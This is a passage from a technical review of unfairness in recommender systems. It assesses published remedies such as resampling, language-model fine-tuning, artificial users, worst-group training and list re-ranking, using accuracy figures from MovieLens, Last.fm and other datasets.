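Asian films almost disappeared from the lists under three methods, but their exposure under BiasedMF and SVD++ was several times their share of ratings. Gómez and colleagues link this to earlier findings that factorization can recommend little-known items. However, these two models were much less accurate than recommending the most popular films. Both are designed to predict star ratings, so a film with a few very high ratings may reach the top of many lists. If so, some of the Asian films' extra exposure came from prediction error.

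European books, by contrast, received almost no places from BiasedMF or SVD++, although they were 10% of the catalogue and had 7% of the ratings. Gómez and colleagues conclude that factorization fails smaller groups when the imbalance is too severe. But BPR, which also uses factorization, gave European books 9.5% of the places. Another possible explanation is that BiasedMF and SVD++ made only one pass over the book data, compared with 20 and 10 passes over the film data, so they may have learned little beyond which books were generally well rated.

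Recommenders favoured American films even though films from other countries had slightly higher average ratings, at 3.61 stars compared with 3.56. But people choose what to watch, so these averages don't show how much users would enjoy foreign films they haven't seen.

### Which share should a group get?

The size of a group's disadvantage depends on whether it is measured against the group's share of ratings or its share of the catalogue. With BPR, European films were 3 percentage points below their share of ratings but 8 points below their share of the catalogue. Catalogue share doesn't reflect demand. Rating share is an imperfect measure of demand, because a group's items may have few ratings only because users rarely saw them.

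Another option is to compare recommendations with each user's own history. Ekstrand and colleagues did this in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (2018) and found that collaborative filtering recommended books by women and men in different proportions from those in readers' profiles. This comparison allows for personal taste. If women wrote 80% of the books in someone's profile, a list with 40% by women would meet a catalogue target of 40% but fit that reader poorly. In *Enhancing recommender systems with provider fairness through preference distribution awareness* (2025), Gómez Yepes, Contreras and colleagues also aim to align makers' visibility with users' preferences.

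None of these comparisons measures prediction error. A more direct test would be to hide some ratings of each group's items and compare the predictions with the hidden ratings.

The results also depend on how the groups are defined. Gómez and colleagues first corrected the balance between American films and all others by reordering the lists. In the list of most popular films, this brought Europe's share of places to within one percentage point of its share of ratings, but Asia still had less than 0.1% of the places. *Bringing Equity to Coarse and Fine-Grained Provider Groups in Recommender Systems*, by Gómez, Contreras and colleagues (2024), found that smaller subgroups within large groups also received too few recommendations.

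With BPR, setting a separate target for each continent almost eliminated the differences from each continent's share of ratings, and NDCG fell only from 0.140 to 0.138. With the most popular films, Asia's share stayed close to zero even with its own target. The method could only reorder the 150 highest-scoring films for each user, and probably very few of those were Asian. If an item's predicted score is far too low, it may never make the list that such a method reorders.

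## Does rebalancing or adding data close the gap?

A service with too little data on some groups can give more weight to the records it already has, or it can add new ones. In experiments so far, reweighting has done little to close the accuracy gap between women and men. Adding data should work better in theory, but researchers have rarely measured how it affects demographic groups.

### Copying women's histories

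After finding lower accuracy for women on Last.fm, Melchiorre and colleagues retrained the same recommenders on resampled data. They copied women's whole listening histories until the training data had as many women as men, and left the test data unchanged.

| Recommender | Women's NDCG, before and after | Men's NDCG, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | 0.117 → 0.116 | 0.129 → 0.124 | 0.012 → 0.008 |
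| MultiVAE | 0.173 → 0.166 | 0.197 → 0.188 | 0.024 → 0.023 |
| ALS | 0.205 → 0.204 | 0.251 → 0.248 | 0.046 → 0.044 |
| ItemKNN | 0.259 → 0.250 | 0.313 → 0.304 | 0.054 → 0.054 |
| SLIM | 0.315 → 0.312 | 0.378 → 0.372 | 0.063 → 0.060 |

The gaps hardly changed. With SLIM, women's accuracy went from 17% below men's to 16% below. Women's average accuracy fell slightly under all five recommenders, so the gap narrowed only where men's accuracy fell more. Only BPR's gap stopped being statistically significant.

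Each training set had about 2,650 women and 9,330 men, so each woman's history appeared about 3.5 times on average after resampling. This raised women's share of the user-track pairs from roughly 16% to 40%. The share stayed below half because women's profiles are shorter than men's.

Copying listening histories has little effect because it adds no information about any one person. The women in the test still had shorter profiles than the men. No test user was in the training data, so copying could help the women in the test only by giving women in the training data more influence over the item vectors, which hold what the model learned about the tracks.

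More influence does not make those vectors more precise. If five women have played a track, repeating their histories adds no evidence about whether a sixth woman would like it. Repetition can also make some estimates noisier, because a few people's choices count several times. For anything that is the same for women and men, an average over the resampled users is about as noisy as an average over 8,250 people, although the training set has nearly 12,000. This extra noise may be why accuracy fell for both groups.

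Copying a group's users can help if a model has dropped the group's pattern of taste for being too weak. In the earlier block example, copying the 20 minority users until there are 80 doubles the strength of their pattern from 14.1 to 28.3. A model that drops patterns with a strength below 20 would then keep it. A model that can keep only one pattern would still drop it unless each minority user appeared more than 16 times.

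Women's low weight in the training data therefore seems to explain little of the gap on Last.fm. The experiment can't rule out that adding more women to the data would help, since new listeners would provide information that copies of existing ones don't.

### Balancing the examples for a language model

Developers can adapt a language model to recommendation by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples from a service's data. In *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (November 2026), Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu tested whether balancing those examples by gender or age would help close the gap. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on MovieLens 1M. Each example listed up to ten films a person had liked, and the model had to predict up to ten that the person liked later.

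The standard training set had 20 examples for each of 4,995 users. To balance it by gender, the researchers kept the total at 99,900 examples but drew half from women and half from men, or about 36 examples per woman and 14 per man. The prompts did not mention anyone's gender or age. For the test, the researchers hid one film per user and counted how often the hidden film appeared among the model's ten recommendations.

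| Fine-tuning examples | Hit rate | Gap between women and men | Gap between under-35s and older users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.47% | 0.45 points | 0.69 points |
| Balanced by gender | 11.32% | 1.21 points | |
| Balanced by age | 12.39% | | 0.38 points |
| Standard, plus facts about films | 12.24% | 0.10 points | 0.32 points |

Balancing by gender lowered the hit rate and widened the measured gap, while balancing by age narrowed the gap and barely reduced the hit rate. But all these gaps could be due to chance. With 1,375 women and 3,620 men in the test, a recommender that served both equally well would still show an average gap of about 0.8 points, or about 0.75 points for the two age groups. The standard model had no clear gap, and the experiment was too small to show whether balancing created or removed one.

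Goksu and colleagues also measured how much the recommendations changed when they added a gender or age to the prompt. After gender balancing, the lists for "male" and "female" versions of the same history overlapped slightly less, with Jaccard similarity falling from 0.811 to 0.792. After age balancing, the similarity between the two age versions rose from 0.841 to 0.847, but adding an age to the prompt affected the two groups less evenly than before.

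After gender balancing, the number of users with a hit fell from about 623 to 565, possibly because men are 72% of the test users and the balanced set had 31% fewer examples from each man. Age balancing changed the data much less, because 43% of the users were already 35 or older. The two results may therefore differ because of how much data each group lost, rather than anything particular to gender or age. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the differences may come from random variation in training.

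In this study, how movie titles were formatted mattered more than balancing. Keeping MovieLens titles in their original form, such as "Matrix, The", instead of rewriting them as "The Matrix", raised the hit rate from 10.67% to 12.47%.

### Asking people for more ratings

New ratings do add information about a person, and they help most when the person has few. In the regression example with 10 factors, a noise variance of 0.8 and no regularization, ten more ratings reduce the expected squared error from 1.69 to 1.22 for someone who has 20. For someone with 144, the average for women in MovieLens 1M, the error falls only from 0.860 to 0.856. A service would therefore gain more by asking people with few ratings in every group to rate more items than by asking all women to do so. This would narrow the gap between groups if one group has more members with few ratings.

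Which items users are asked to rate also matters. The 40 ratings from the student in the earlier example gave little information about her taste for science. Ten more ratings of her usual kind of course would reduce the expected squared error from 1.18 to 1.10. Ten ratings of courses that varied fully in how scientific they were would instead reduce it to 1.00.

People can rate only films they know, so asking about an obscure film usually produces no rating. Popular films get more ratings, but if nearly everyone likes a film, a person's rating of it reveals little about their taste. MovieLens therefore asked new members about films that were both popular and divisive.

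Li and colleagues simulated a service that asked every user questions, and the gaps between groups widened as the data grew. The simulation doesn't show what would happen if a service asked only people with short profiles.

Collecting more data takes time and requires the people who have shared the least to share more, which some may have chosen not to do. Benhamouda and Joye's method keeps people's ratings private, so it could reduce how much they have to disclose.

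### Using text when histories are short

A service can also use a language model to predict better from a user's short history, because the model can draw on text about the items as well as on other users' records.

*Efficient and Responsible Adaptation of Large Language Models for Robust Top-k Recommendations* (Kaur, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used language models only for people whom an ordinary recommender served badly. It expands a paper of the same title by Kaur and Shah (2024). Both papers measure quality with AUC, the chance that the recommender ranks an item the person liked above one with no recorded interaction. Random ranking has an expected AUC of 0.5. A "weak user" has an AUC of 0.5 or less and fewer ratings than average.

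For each weak user, the researchers gave a language model the person's history and a shuffled list of candidate items to rank. Everyone else kept the ordinary recommendations. On MovieLens 1M, GPT-4 raised the average AUC of weak users from 0.40 to 0.69 when the ordinary recommender was GRU4Rec, a neural network that uses the order of a person's interactions. Overall, the method reduced the number of weak users by about 12%.

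These gains probably overstate the benefit. The researchers identified weak users by how badly the first recommender had ranked their hidden items, then scored the language model on the same items. Even random ranking would have raised the average from 0.40 to about 0.5. The candidate lists also included the hidden items, which a live service could not guarantee.

Kaur and colleagues did not compare demographic groups. Their method would narrow a gender gap if women were more likely than men to be weak users and the language model predicted both groups' tastes equally well. The researchers found that many people with short profiles already received good recommendations, so a service that selected people by profile length alone would include many who didn't need help.

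The researchers assumed that a language model takes about eight seconds per user, compared with 0.02 seconds for an ordinary recommender. Using the language model only for weak users cut the text it had to process for MovieLens by about two thirds. With GPT-4, the service also has to send those users' histories to OpenAI, which it could avoid by running an open model itself. The tests used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3, and current models might do better.

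Goksu and colleagues instead added 7,683 questions and answers about films' genres and plots to their model's training data. The measured gaps by gender and age both shrank, but the original gaps could already have been due to chance.

### Artificial users

A service could also invent records. Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella (2018), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, proposed adding a few artificial users whose ratings make the predictions for real users fairer. They call these ratings antidote data, because the technique comes from research on attackers who "poison" recommenders with fake ratings. Their method works as follows:

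1. Give a few artificial users arbitrary ratings, and train a matrix factorization model on the real and artificial ratings together.
2. Measure how unequal the errors are for real users, and calculate how a small change in each artificial rating would affect that inequality.
3. Adjust the artificial ratings in the direction that reduces the inequality, and retrain.
4. Repeat until the ratings settle.

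The artificial ratings work by changing the item vectors. With regularization, the vector of an item is:

item vector = (Σ *u uᵀ* + Σ *a aᵀ* + λ*I*)⁻¹ (Σ *r u* + Σ *s a*)

Here *u* and *r* are the vectors and ratings of the real users who rated the item, *a* and *s* are those of the artificial users, and *I* is the identity matrix. Artificial users can therefore pull a film's vector in a chosen direction. Their term *a aᵀ* also appears in the same place in the formula as the regularization constant λ, so they may partly act like a stronger penalty.

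The researchers tested the method on 1,000 MovieLens users and 1,000 films, with genres as the groups. They measured unfairness as the variance of the genres' average squared errors. Adding five artificial users reduced this variance on hidden ratings from 0.0088 to 0.0035. Adding one had almost no effect, and adding 50 did slightly worse than adding five. Errors fell for every genre, and fell most for documentaries and horror films, which started with the largest errors.

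The method requires no effort or new disclosures from real users. But the test used the most active users and the most frequently rated films, so 36% of user-film pairs had ratings, compared with about 4% in the whole dataset. Film genres also differ from demographic groups because one person rates films in many genres.

Antidote data had less encouraging results in a later test on women and men. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Data Augmentation*, tried it on the full set of MovieLens users. NDCG was 0.232, lower than the 0.250 for BPR without any remedy, and one of the two measures of unfairness was also worse.

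### Generated interactions

Chen and colleagues proposed generating interactions for real users instead. They assume that for every item a man has chosen, some woman would choose a similar one, and vice versa. They create the similar item by adding a little noise to the original item's vector, then train the model as if a woman had chosen it. They do the same for items people have not chosen, and limit how many artificial records the model uses at each step.

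With BPR and lists of 20 items, NDCG fell from 0.250 to 0.232 on MovieLens and from 0.160 to 0.158 on Last.fm. Both measures of unfairness improved. The first compares how many women and men receive each item. The second counts only recommendations that match a hidden interaction, and it fell from 0.687 to 0.656 on MovieLens and from 0.645 to 0.583 on Last.fm.

These scores compare how many women and men receive each item, not how accurate their recommendations are. The formula divides the difference between the two numbers by their total, so a score of zero requires equal numbers. This is a problem because women are only 28% of MovieLens users. A film that women and men were equally likely to receive would score about 0.43. For it to score zero, a woman would have to be about two and a half times as likely as a man to receive it. Chen and colleagues don't give separate NDCG scores for women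 and men, so their results don't show whether the accuracy gap closed.

Chen's method also assumes that groups have similar preferences, as the 2025 paper *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* notes. If women like musicals more than men do, adding made-up data about men liking musicals will make the data more balanced but less accurate. The 2025 paper's own method tries to remove information about users' group membership while preserving information about what they like.

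Generated records can also repeat the errors of the model that produced them. *SimAug* (2025) compared two ways of generating user-item interactions. Records based on a recommender's own vectors widened the accuracy gap between popular and unpopular items, because the recommender had learned little about the unpopular ones. The other method used item descriptions, processed with a language model, which supplied information missing from the interaction matrix. Those records generally improved accuracy for both kinds of item and narrowed the gap.

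### When other users change the data

Users can add data themselves. On TikTok, readers have organised to interact more with books by marginalised authors, whom they believe the algorithm suppresses. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 people who use recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people see.

In their theory, this could help readers with niche tastes because people in the majority strengthen the minority's pattern when they interact with a niche item, and the pattern may then be strong enough for the recommender to keep. The boost has to be large enough for that, but not so large that the recommender misclassifies the participants as members of the minority.

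The range of recommender limits for which added ratings help can be narrow. In the block example, the minority's pattern has a strength of 14.14. If 40 of the 80 majority users give one niche item a score of 1.2, where an ordinary like scores 1, the strength rises to 14.25. If the recommender's limit is between those two values, every minority user gets an item they like, and the majority's recommendations stay the same. A score of 3 raises the strength to 15.6, which would overcome a higher limit, but the recommender would also suggest the niche item to the 40 participants, who don't want it.

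Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea by changing the Goodreads data behind their book recommender. In the altered data, 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books each added one of ten niche books to their shelf, along with older books by one, three or seven of the niche authors. Recommendations improved significantly for the targeted niche readers, who were grouped by taste rather than demographics, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changed.

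A campaign that needs four fifths of mainstream readers would be hard to organise, and those readers would have to record interests they don't have. The platform would carry little of the burden. In the theory, a successful campaign also benefits a platform that values accurate recommendations or more activity. Bots and other coordinated groups could use the same mechanism to change what people see for their own purposes.

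## Can a different training objective or re-ranking close the gap, and who pays?

A service can also train its model towards a different objective or reorder the lists it produces, without changing its data. Neither step adds information about users, so the gap between groups can narrow only if the model makes better use of the data it has on the worse-served group or if the better-served group's recommendations get worse.

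The second outcome is called levelling down, which researchers define in two ways. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) uses the term for any fairness gained by bringing better-served groups down to the level of the others. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* reserves it for cases where some group loses and no group gains. If a remedy lowers NDCG by 0.10 for men and raises it by 0.01 for women, it is levelling down in the broad sense but not the strict one.

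As part of a legal settlement, Meta built a system to even out who sees certain ads. The Meta audit found that the system improved the scores the settlement required but also made the ads more expensive, so people saw fewer ads for opportunities. In simulations of ad delivery, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* prevented strict levelling down by requiring the platform to show as many of these ads as before.

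### Penalising unfair errors

Yao and Huang add one of their unfairness measures to the quantity that training minimises:

training objective = squared error + penalty on large vector entries + unfairness

Suppose a film's predicted ratings are on average 0.4 stars too low for the five women who rated it and 0.1 stars too high for the 20 men. Its value unfairness is the difference between these errors, 0.5 stars. Training with a penalty on value unfairness can reduce it by raising the women's predictions or lowering the men's. Each woman's prediction makes up a fifth of her group's average and each man's a twentieth of his, so the penalty pushes each woman's prediction four times as hard as each man's.

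A penalty on value unfairness worked much better in the simulated course data, with both biases present, than on real film ratings.

| | Courses, without and with penalty | MovieLens, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Value unfairness | 0.649 → 0.245 | 0.234 → 0.223 |
| Overestimation unfairness | 0.544 → 0.199 | 0.153 → 0.148 |
| Underestimation unfairness | 0.107 → 0.063 | 0.107 → 0.102 |
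| Squared error | 0.317 → 0.130 | 0.887 → 0.886 |

Value unfairness fell by 62% in the simulation but by 5% on MovieLens, perhaps partly because the real data had less systematic unfairness to remove. Suppose 15 women and 45 men have hidden ratings for a film, and individual predictions miss by about 0.94 stars, as the squared error implies. Chance alone would then produce a value unfairness of about 0.22, even if the predictions were right on average for both groups.

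Yao and Huang warn that when ratings are especially sparse, reducing unfairness on the training data does not always reduce it on hidden ratings. If only three women have rated a film and individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.9 stars, their average error has a standard error of 0.52 stars, compared with 0.16 for 30 women. For rarely rated films, the penalty therefore mostly corrects for chance variation in the training data. The MovieLens test also excluded the people with the least data, keeping only the 2,953 users who had rated at least 50 of the selected films.

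Penalising one kind of unfairness can increase another. In the simulation, penalising absolute unfairness raised underestimation unfairness from 0.107 to 0.135. Penalising non-parity, the difference between the groups' average predictions, reduced it but raised value unfairness to 0.697.

A model could satisfy the value penalty by making equally large errors in the same direction for both groups, although the squared-error term discourages this. Yao and Huang don't report separate errors for women and men. In the simulation, average error fell by more than half, so it must have fallen for at least one gender. On MovieLens, average error barely changed, so any improvement for one gender was either very small or offset by worse predictions for the other.

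### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all records, where loss is the model's measure of error, so a group with few records has little influence. One alternative is to give each group equal weight. Another, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

choose the model that minimises max(group 1's average loss, group 2's average loss, …)

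In the earlier example, the majority would rate the film four stars on average and the minority two, and 80% of the ratings come from the majority. Suppose the system must make the same prediction for everyone, and that individual ratings have a variance of 0.2 within the majority and 1.0 within the minority.

| Training | Prediction | Majority's squared error | Minority's squared error | Average over ratings |
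|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.6 stars | 0.36 | 3.56 | 1.00 |
| Equal weight per group | 3.0 stars | 1.20 | 2.00 | 1.36 |
| Worst group | 2.8 stars | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |

Worst-group training favors the minority more than equal weighting does here because the minority's ratings are also harder to predict. In an extreme case, if the variance within the minority were 5, the method would predict two stars for everyone. Compared with equal weighting, this would reduce the minority's error from 6.0 to 5.0 but raise the majority's from 1.2 to 4.2. The trade-off is unusually severe in this example because everyone gets the same prediction. A recommender with a vector for each user can often reduce one group's error with little increase in another's.

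Wen, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally-robust Recommendations for Improving Worst-case User Experience*, adapted the method to recommenders. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute each group's loss on a small batch of records.
2. Blend it into a running average of that group's past losses. This matters for sparse groups, whose losses vary a lot from batch to batch.
3. Multiply each group's weight by *e* to the power of (step size × running average), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
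4. Update the model, with each group's loss counted according to its weight.

In the film example, the minority's weight would settle at 0.6, three times its share of the ratings.

Wen and colleagues grouped people by taste instead of demographics. "Blockbuster" users mostly choose popular items, "niche" users mostly choose unpopular ones, and "diverse" users fall in between. The table shows recall in lists of 100 items.

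| Data and training | Blockbuster | Diverse | Niche | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 20M, ordinary | 0.457 | 0.261 | 0.193 | 0.356 |
| MovieLens 20M, weighted by group size | 0.460 | 0.260 | 0.192 | 0.357 |
| MovieLens 20M, worst group | 0.451 | 0.288 | 0.222 | 0.365 |
| Amazon books, ordinary | 0.129 | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Amazon books, weighted by group size | 0.119 | 0.124 | 0.194 | 0.130 |
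| Amazon books, worst group | 0.139 | 0.152 | 0.161 | 0.146 |

On MovieLens, worst-group training lowered scores for the best-served users by 0.006 and raised them for the worst-served by 0.029. On Amazon, it raised scores for all three groups. Weighting by group size did not help the worst-served group on MovieLens, and on Amazon it mainly helped niche readers, who were the smallest group but already had the best recommendations. Remedies based on the assumption that the smallest group is the worst served can therefore widen the gap.

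These results provide little evidence about the effects of sparse data, because niche users, who got the worst recommendations, also had the longest profiles. They are 17% of the MovieLens users but supply about a third of the ratings.

### Worst-case training without group labels

Worst-group training requires a group label for every user, but many users don't state their age or gender. *Fair Recommendations with Limited Sensitive Attributes* (2024) applies the same worst-case reasoning to the missing labels by training a model to be fair under a range of possible labels instead of a single guess.

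A simpler option is to ignore groups and train on the users with the highest losses. Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation*, using conditional value at risk (CVaR). At a level of 30%, CVaR minimises the average loss of the 30 users with the highest losses in a batch of 100. They used a neural recommender that predicts the next item in a sequence, with data from 22,178 users of the online shop Retailrocket. In one test they divided users by profile length into three groups, each supplying a third of the training data. The table shows NDCG for lists of 20.

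| Training | Short profiles | Medium profiles | Long profiles | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.191 | 0.337 | 0.229 | 0.225 |
| Weighted by group size | 0.194 | 0.340 | 0.230 | 0.228 |
| Worst group | 0.201 | 0.347 | 0.277 | 0.237 |
| CVaR | 0.207 | 0.344 | 0.271 | 0.240 |

This is more relevant to sparse data because people with short profiles had the least accurate recommendations and made up about three quarters of users. Both robust methods improved results for every group. But worst-group training left the gap between short and medium profiles at 0.146, the same as ordinary training, and CVaR narrowed it only to 0.137. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that worst-group training helped people with short profiles.

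All the groups gained, so ordinary training was probably not making full use of the data for any of them. The robust methods also had an extra setting to tune, which may have given them a small advantage.

CVaR also does not require choosing which groups matter. When Acharya and colleagues divided users by both taste and profile length, worst-group training worked less well with the taste groups than with the length groups, and a service would not know in advance which to pick. But the people with the highest losses in a batch may have erratic habits. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that concentrating too much on any hard subset can mean training on outliers and noise.

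### Reordering the lists

A service can leave its model alone and change only the final lists. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, did this to help less active users. They started with a longer list of candidates for each person and chose ten items from it so as to:

maximise the total predicted score of all chosen items, subject to |active users' average accuracy − inactive users' average accuracy| ≤ ε

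A smaller ε lowers the largest gap allowed. Suppose an active user's list has four hits and an inactive user's has one. The software can narrow the gap by moving a hit from 12th place into the inactive user's list, or by replacing one of the active user's hits with something she doesn't want. That replacement barely changes the objective if the two items have similar predicted scores.

Both moves require knowing which items are hits. *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rahmani, Naghiaei and colleagues, 2022) reports that the original method assumed this information was available when the lists were reordered. The operators of a live service don't know what people will buy next, so Rahmani and colleagues repeated the experiment with relevance estimated from the training data, using eight datasets, six recommenders and two ways of grouping users.

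The table shows NDCG before and after reordering for one of Li and colleagues' tests and two of Rahmani and colleagues'. The last column is calculated from their figures. The grocery scores are much higher because that test ranked each person's hidden items against only 100 others.

| Data and better-served group | Better-served group | Everyone else | All users | Share of narrowing due to losses |
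|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon groceries, most active 5% | 0.683 → 0.500 | 0.361 → 0.392 | 0.389 → 0.401 | 86% |
| Epinions (product reviews), most active 5% | 0.087 → 0.055 | 0.043 → 0.049 | 0.045 → 0.049 | 85% |
| Last.fm, 20% with the most popular items in their profiles | 0.081 → 0.054 | 0.050 → 0.053 | 0.056 → 0.054 | 88% |

In all three cases the gap closed mostly because the better-served users lost accuracy. The other users gained a little, so this is levelling down in the broad sense but not the strict one. In the grocery data, each active user lost about six times as much as each inactive user gained. With the strictest limit, an ε of zero, active users' NDCG fell below that of inactive users.

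Average accuracy rose in the first two tests only because so few people were in the better-served group. When that group grew to 20% of users on Last.fm, the average fell. This matters for demographic gaps because the better-served group is often the majority. Men are 72% of MovieLens 1M users. If reordering lowered NDCG by 0.06 for each man and raised it by 0.01 for each woman, roughly the ratio in the grocery test, average NDCG would fall by 0.04.

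Reordering also narrowed the gap least where data was sparsest. Across Rahmani and colleagues' eight datasets, the reduction in the gap between active and inactive users correlated at 0.72 with the average number of interactions per user. The two Amazon datasets had the fewest interactions, about 15 per user, and the smallest reductions. Eight datasets are too few to establish the cause, but reordering can promote only items the model has already scored, and those scores are least reliable when profiles are short.

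On Last.fm, two of the six recommenders were already more accurate for less active users, so they had no gap to close. For the recommender in the last row of the table, grouping users by how many popular items they had played, rather than by activity, made the gap about three times as wide.

### Removing demographic information from user vectors

A user's vector can reveal their gender even if the model never received it, because the vector summarises what they have watched or played. Some methods try to remove this information. In adversarial training, a classifier is trained to predict each user's gender from their vector, while the recommender adjusts the vectors to make those predictions fail. Other methods change the history that the recommender uses as input by adding or removing a few items.

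Researchers usually test the result by training a new classifier on the vectors and reporting its AUC, which here is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance. In March 2026, Vassøy, Kille and Langseth, in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, checked whether this test also predicts how similar women's and men's recommendations are. To measure that similarity, they tried to guess users' gender and age from their top 40 recommendations.

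Hiding demographics in the vectors made the lists more alike. But on MovieLens 1M, gender and age could hardly be predicted from the lists by the time the AUC for predicting them from the vectors had fallen to about 0.6. Lowering that AUC further towards 0.5, the level expected by chance, would probably have made recommendations less accurate without making the lists any more similar. Two methods with the same AUC for the vectors could also produce lists that differed by gender to different degrees. Vassøy and colleagues conclude that this AUC is at best an upper limit on how much demographics can affect recommendations.

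They are also sceptical of earlier studies that reported perfect scores of 0.5 on such data. Most of those studies tested users who were also in the training data, so a model could learn to hide those users' gender without learning to hide anyone else's.

None of this shows that women get more accurate recommendations. Removing information about gender can also remove information about taste, which should matter most for people with short profiles because the model has little other data about them. In Yao and Huang's MovieLens figures, women rate musicals 0.21 stars higher than men on average. If a new user's vector contains no information about gender, the best prediction for a typical musical is the average over all users, which is 0.15 stars too low for women but only 0.06 too high for men.

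Vassøy and colleagues suggest that the right goal depends on whether the recorded preferences can be trusted. Past data used for career recommendations may exaggerate how much women's and men's interests differ, which is a reason to make the lists recommended to each group more alike. Where differences in taste are real and stable, they think equal accuracy may be the better goal.

### Do published remedies hold up?

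In *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022), Boratto, Fenu and colleagues collected 15 published methods for reducing unfairness between users and could reproduce only eight. They compared these eight using the same test procedure, with groups defined by gender and age. Few of the methods reduced unfairness substantially, and the minority group did not always get the worse recommendations.

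Much of the earlier evidence came from studies that each used their own data and measures and compared a new method only with a model that had no remedy. In a 2023 follow-up, *Practical Perspectives of Consumer Fairness in Recommendation*, the same researchers recommend testing remedies on several datasets and more than one demographic attribute, and considering the size, sparsity and imbalance of the data when choosing a method.

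The newer comparisons only partly fill this gap. Acharya and colleagues report accuracy for each group, but their groups are based on taste and profile length. Vassøy and colleagues study gender and age, but they measure how similar the lists are rather than accuracy. Neither study shows how a remedy changes accuracy for women and for men.

### Equal, good enough, or best for the worst-off?

Researchers also disagree about what a remedy should achieve. Suppose a service has an average NDCG of 0.30 for women and 0.38 for men and can choose among three changes.

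| Outcome | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current service | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Make men's lists worse | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Improve both equally | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Help women at men's expense | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

Li and colleagues define fairness as equal average quality for both groups. By that standard alone, making men's lists worse would count as an improvement, even though no woman would benefit. This is the levelling-down objection to equality as a goal. In practice, researchers who want equal quality also try to keep recommendations accurate, and many settle for a smaller gap. *In-processing User Constrained Dominant Sets for User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) proposes a way to narrow the gap between active and inactive users, but describes fully equal performance as usually impossible in real systems.

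Ekstrand and Pera (2022), in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, argue that minimising gaps is often the wrong goal because good recommendations are not scarce. One listener's good playlist doesn't make anyone else's worse. They see a gap as a symptom of the system failing some users, and warn that training to minimise it can make users compete unnecessarily. They would rather fix the cause. For example, a music service that works badly in one region because it has poor information about local songs could improve that information.

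This argument is weaker when people compete for what the system recommends. If a job site shows suitable vacancies to men sooner than to women, men may fill them first. Making the men's recommendations worse could then improve women's chances, so the gap itself does harm.

A minimum standard does not reward making results worse for one group when that helps no one else. De Pasquale and colleagues distinguish between guaranteeing every group a minimum and requiring full equality. They discuss groups of items, but the same choice arises for users. The service could meet a minimum NDCG of 0.32 either by improving results equally for both groups or by improving them for women while worsening them for men. The minimum is difficult to set because a low one would change nothing, and a high one might be out of reach for people with very short profiles. Once both groups meet the minimum, it also does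 not limit the gap between them.

Worst-group training instead ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off group does, a principle Wen and colleagues trace to the philosopher John Rawls. In this example, it favours helping women even though men's score falls, since 0.34 is the highest score the worse-served group can get. It would never favour harming men for no benefit to women. But it gives no weight to the size of other groups' losses, so it would still choose 0.34 for women and 0.35 for men over 0.33 and 0.41, even though men would lose 0.06 and women would gain only 0.01.

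*Aligning Performance with Contribution* (October 2026) proposes that users who contribute more to the system should get recommendations at least as good as those given to users who contribute less, and that people with similar contributions should be treated alike. It rejects equality between groups with different amounts of data, so a group with less data could have larger errors without any unfairness. Under this rule, it would also be unfair for light users to get better recommendations than heavy ones, as Ji and Zhang's team found on three of their four datasets. If people contribute little because the service has always served them badly, their low contribution would justify continuing to serve them badly.
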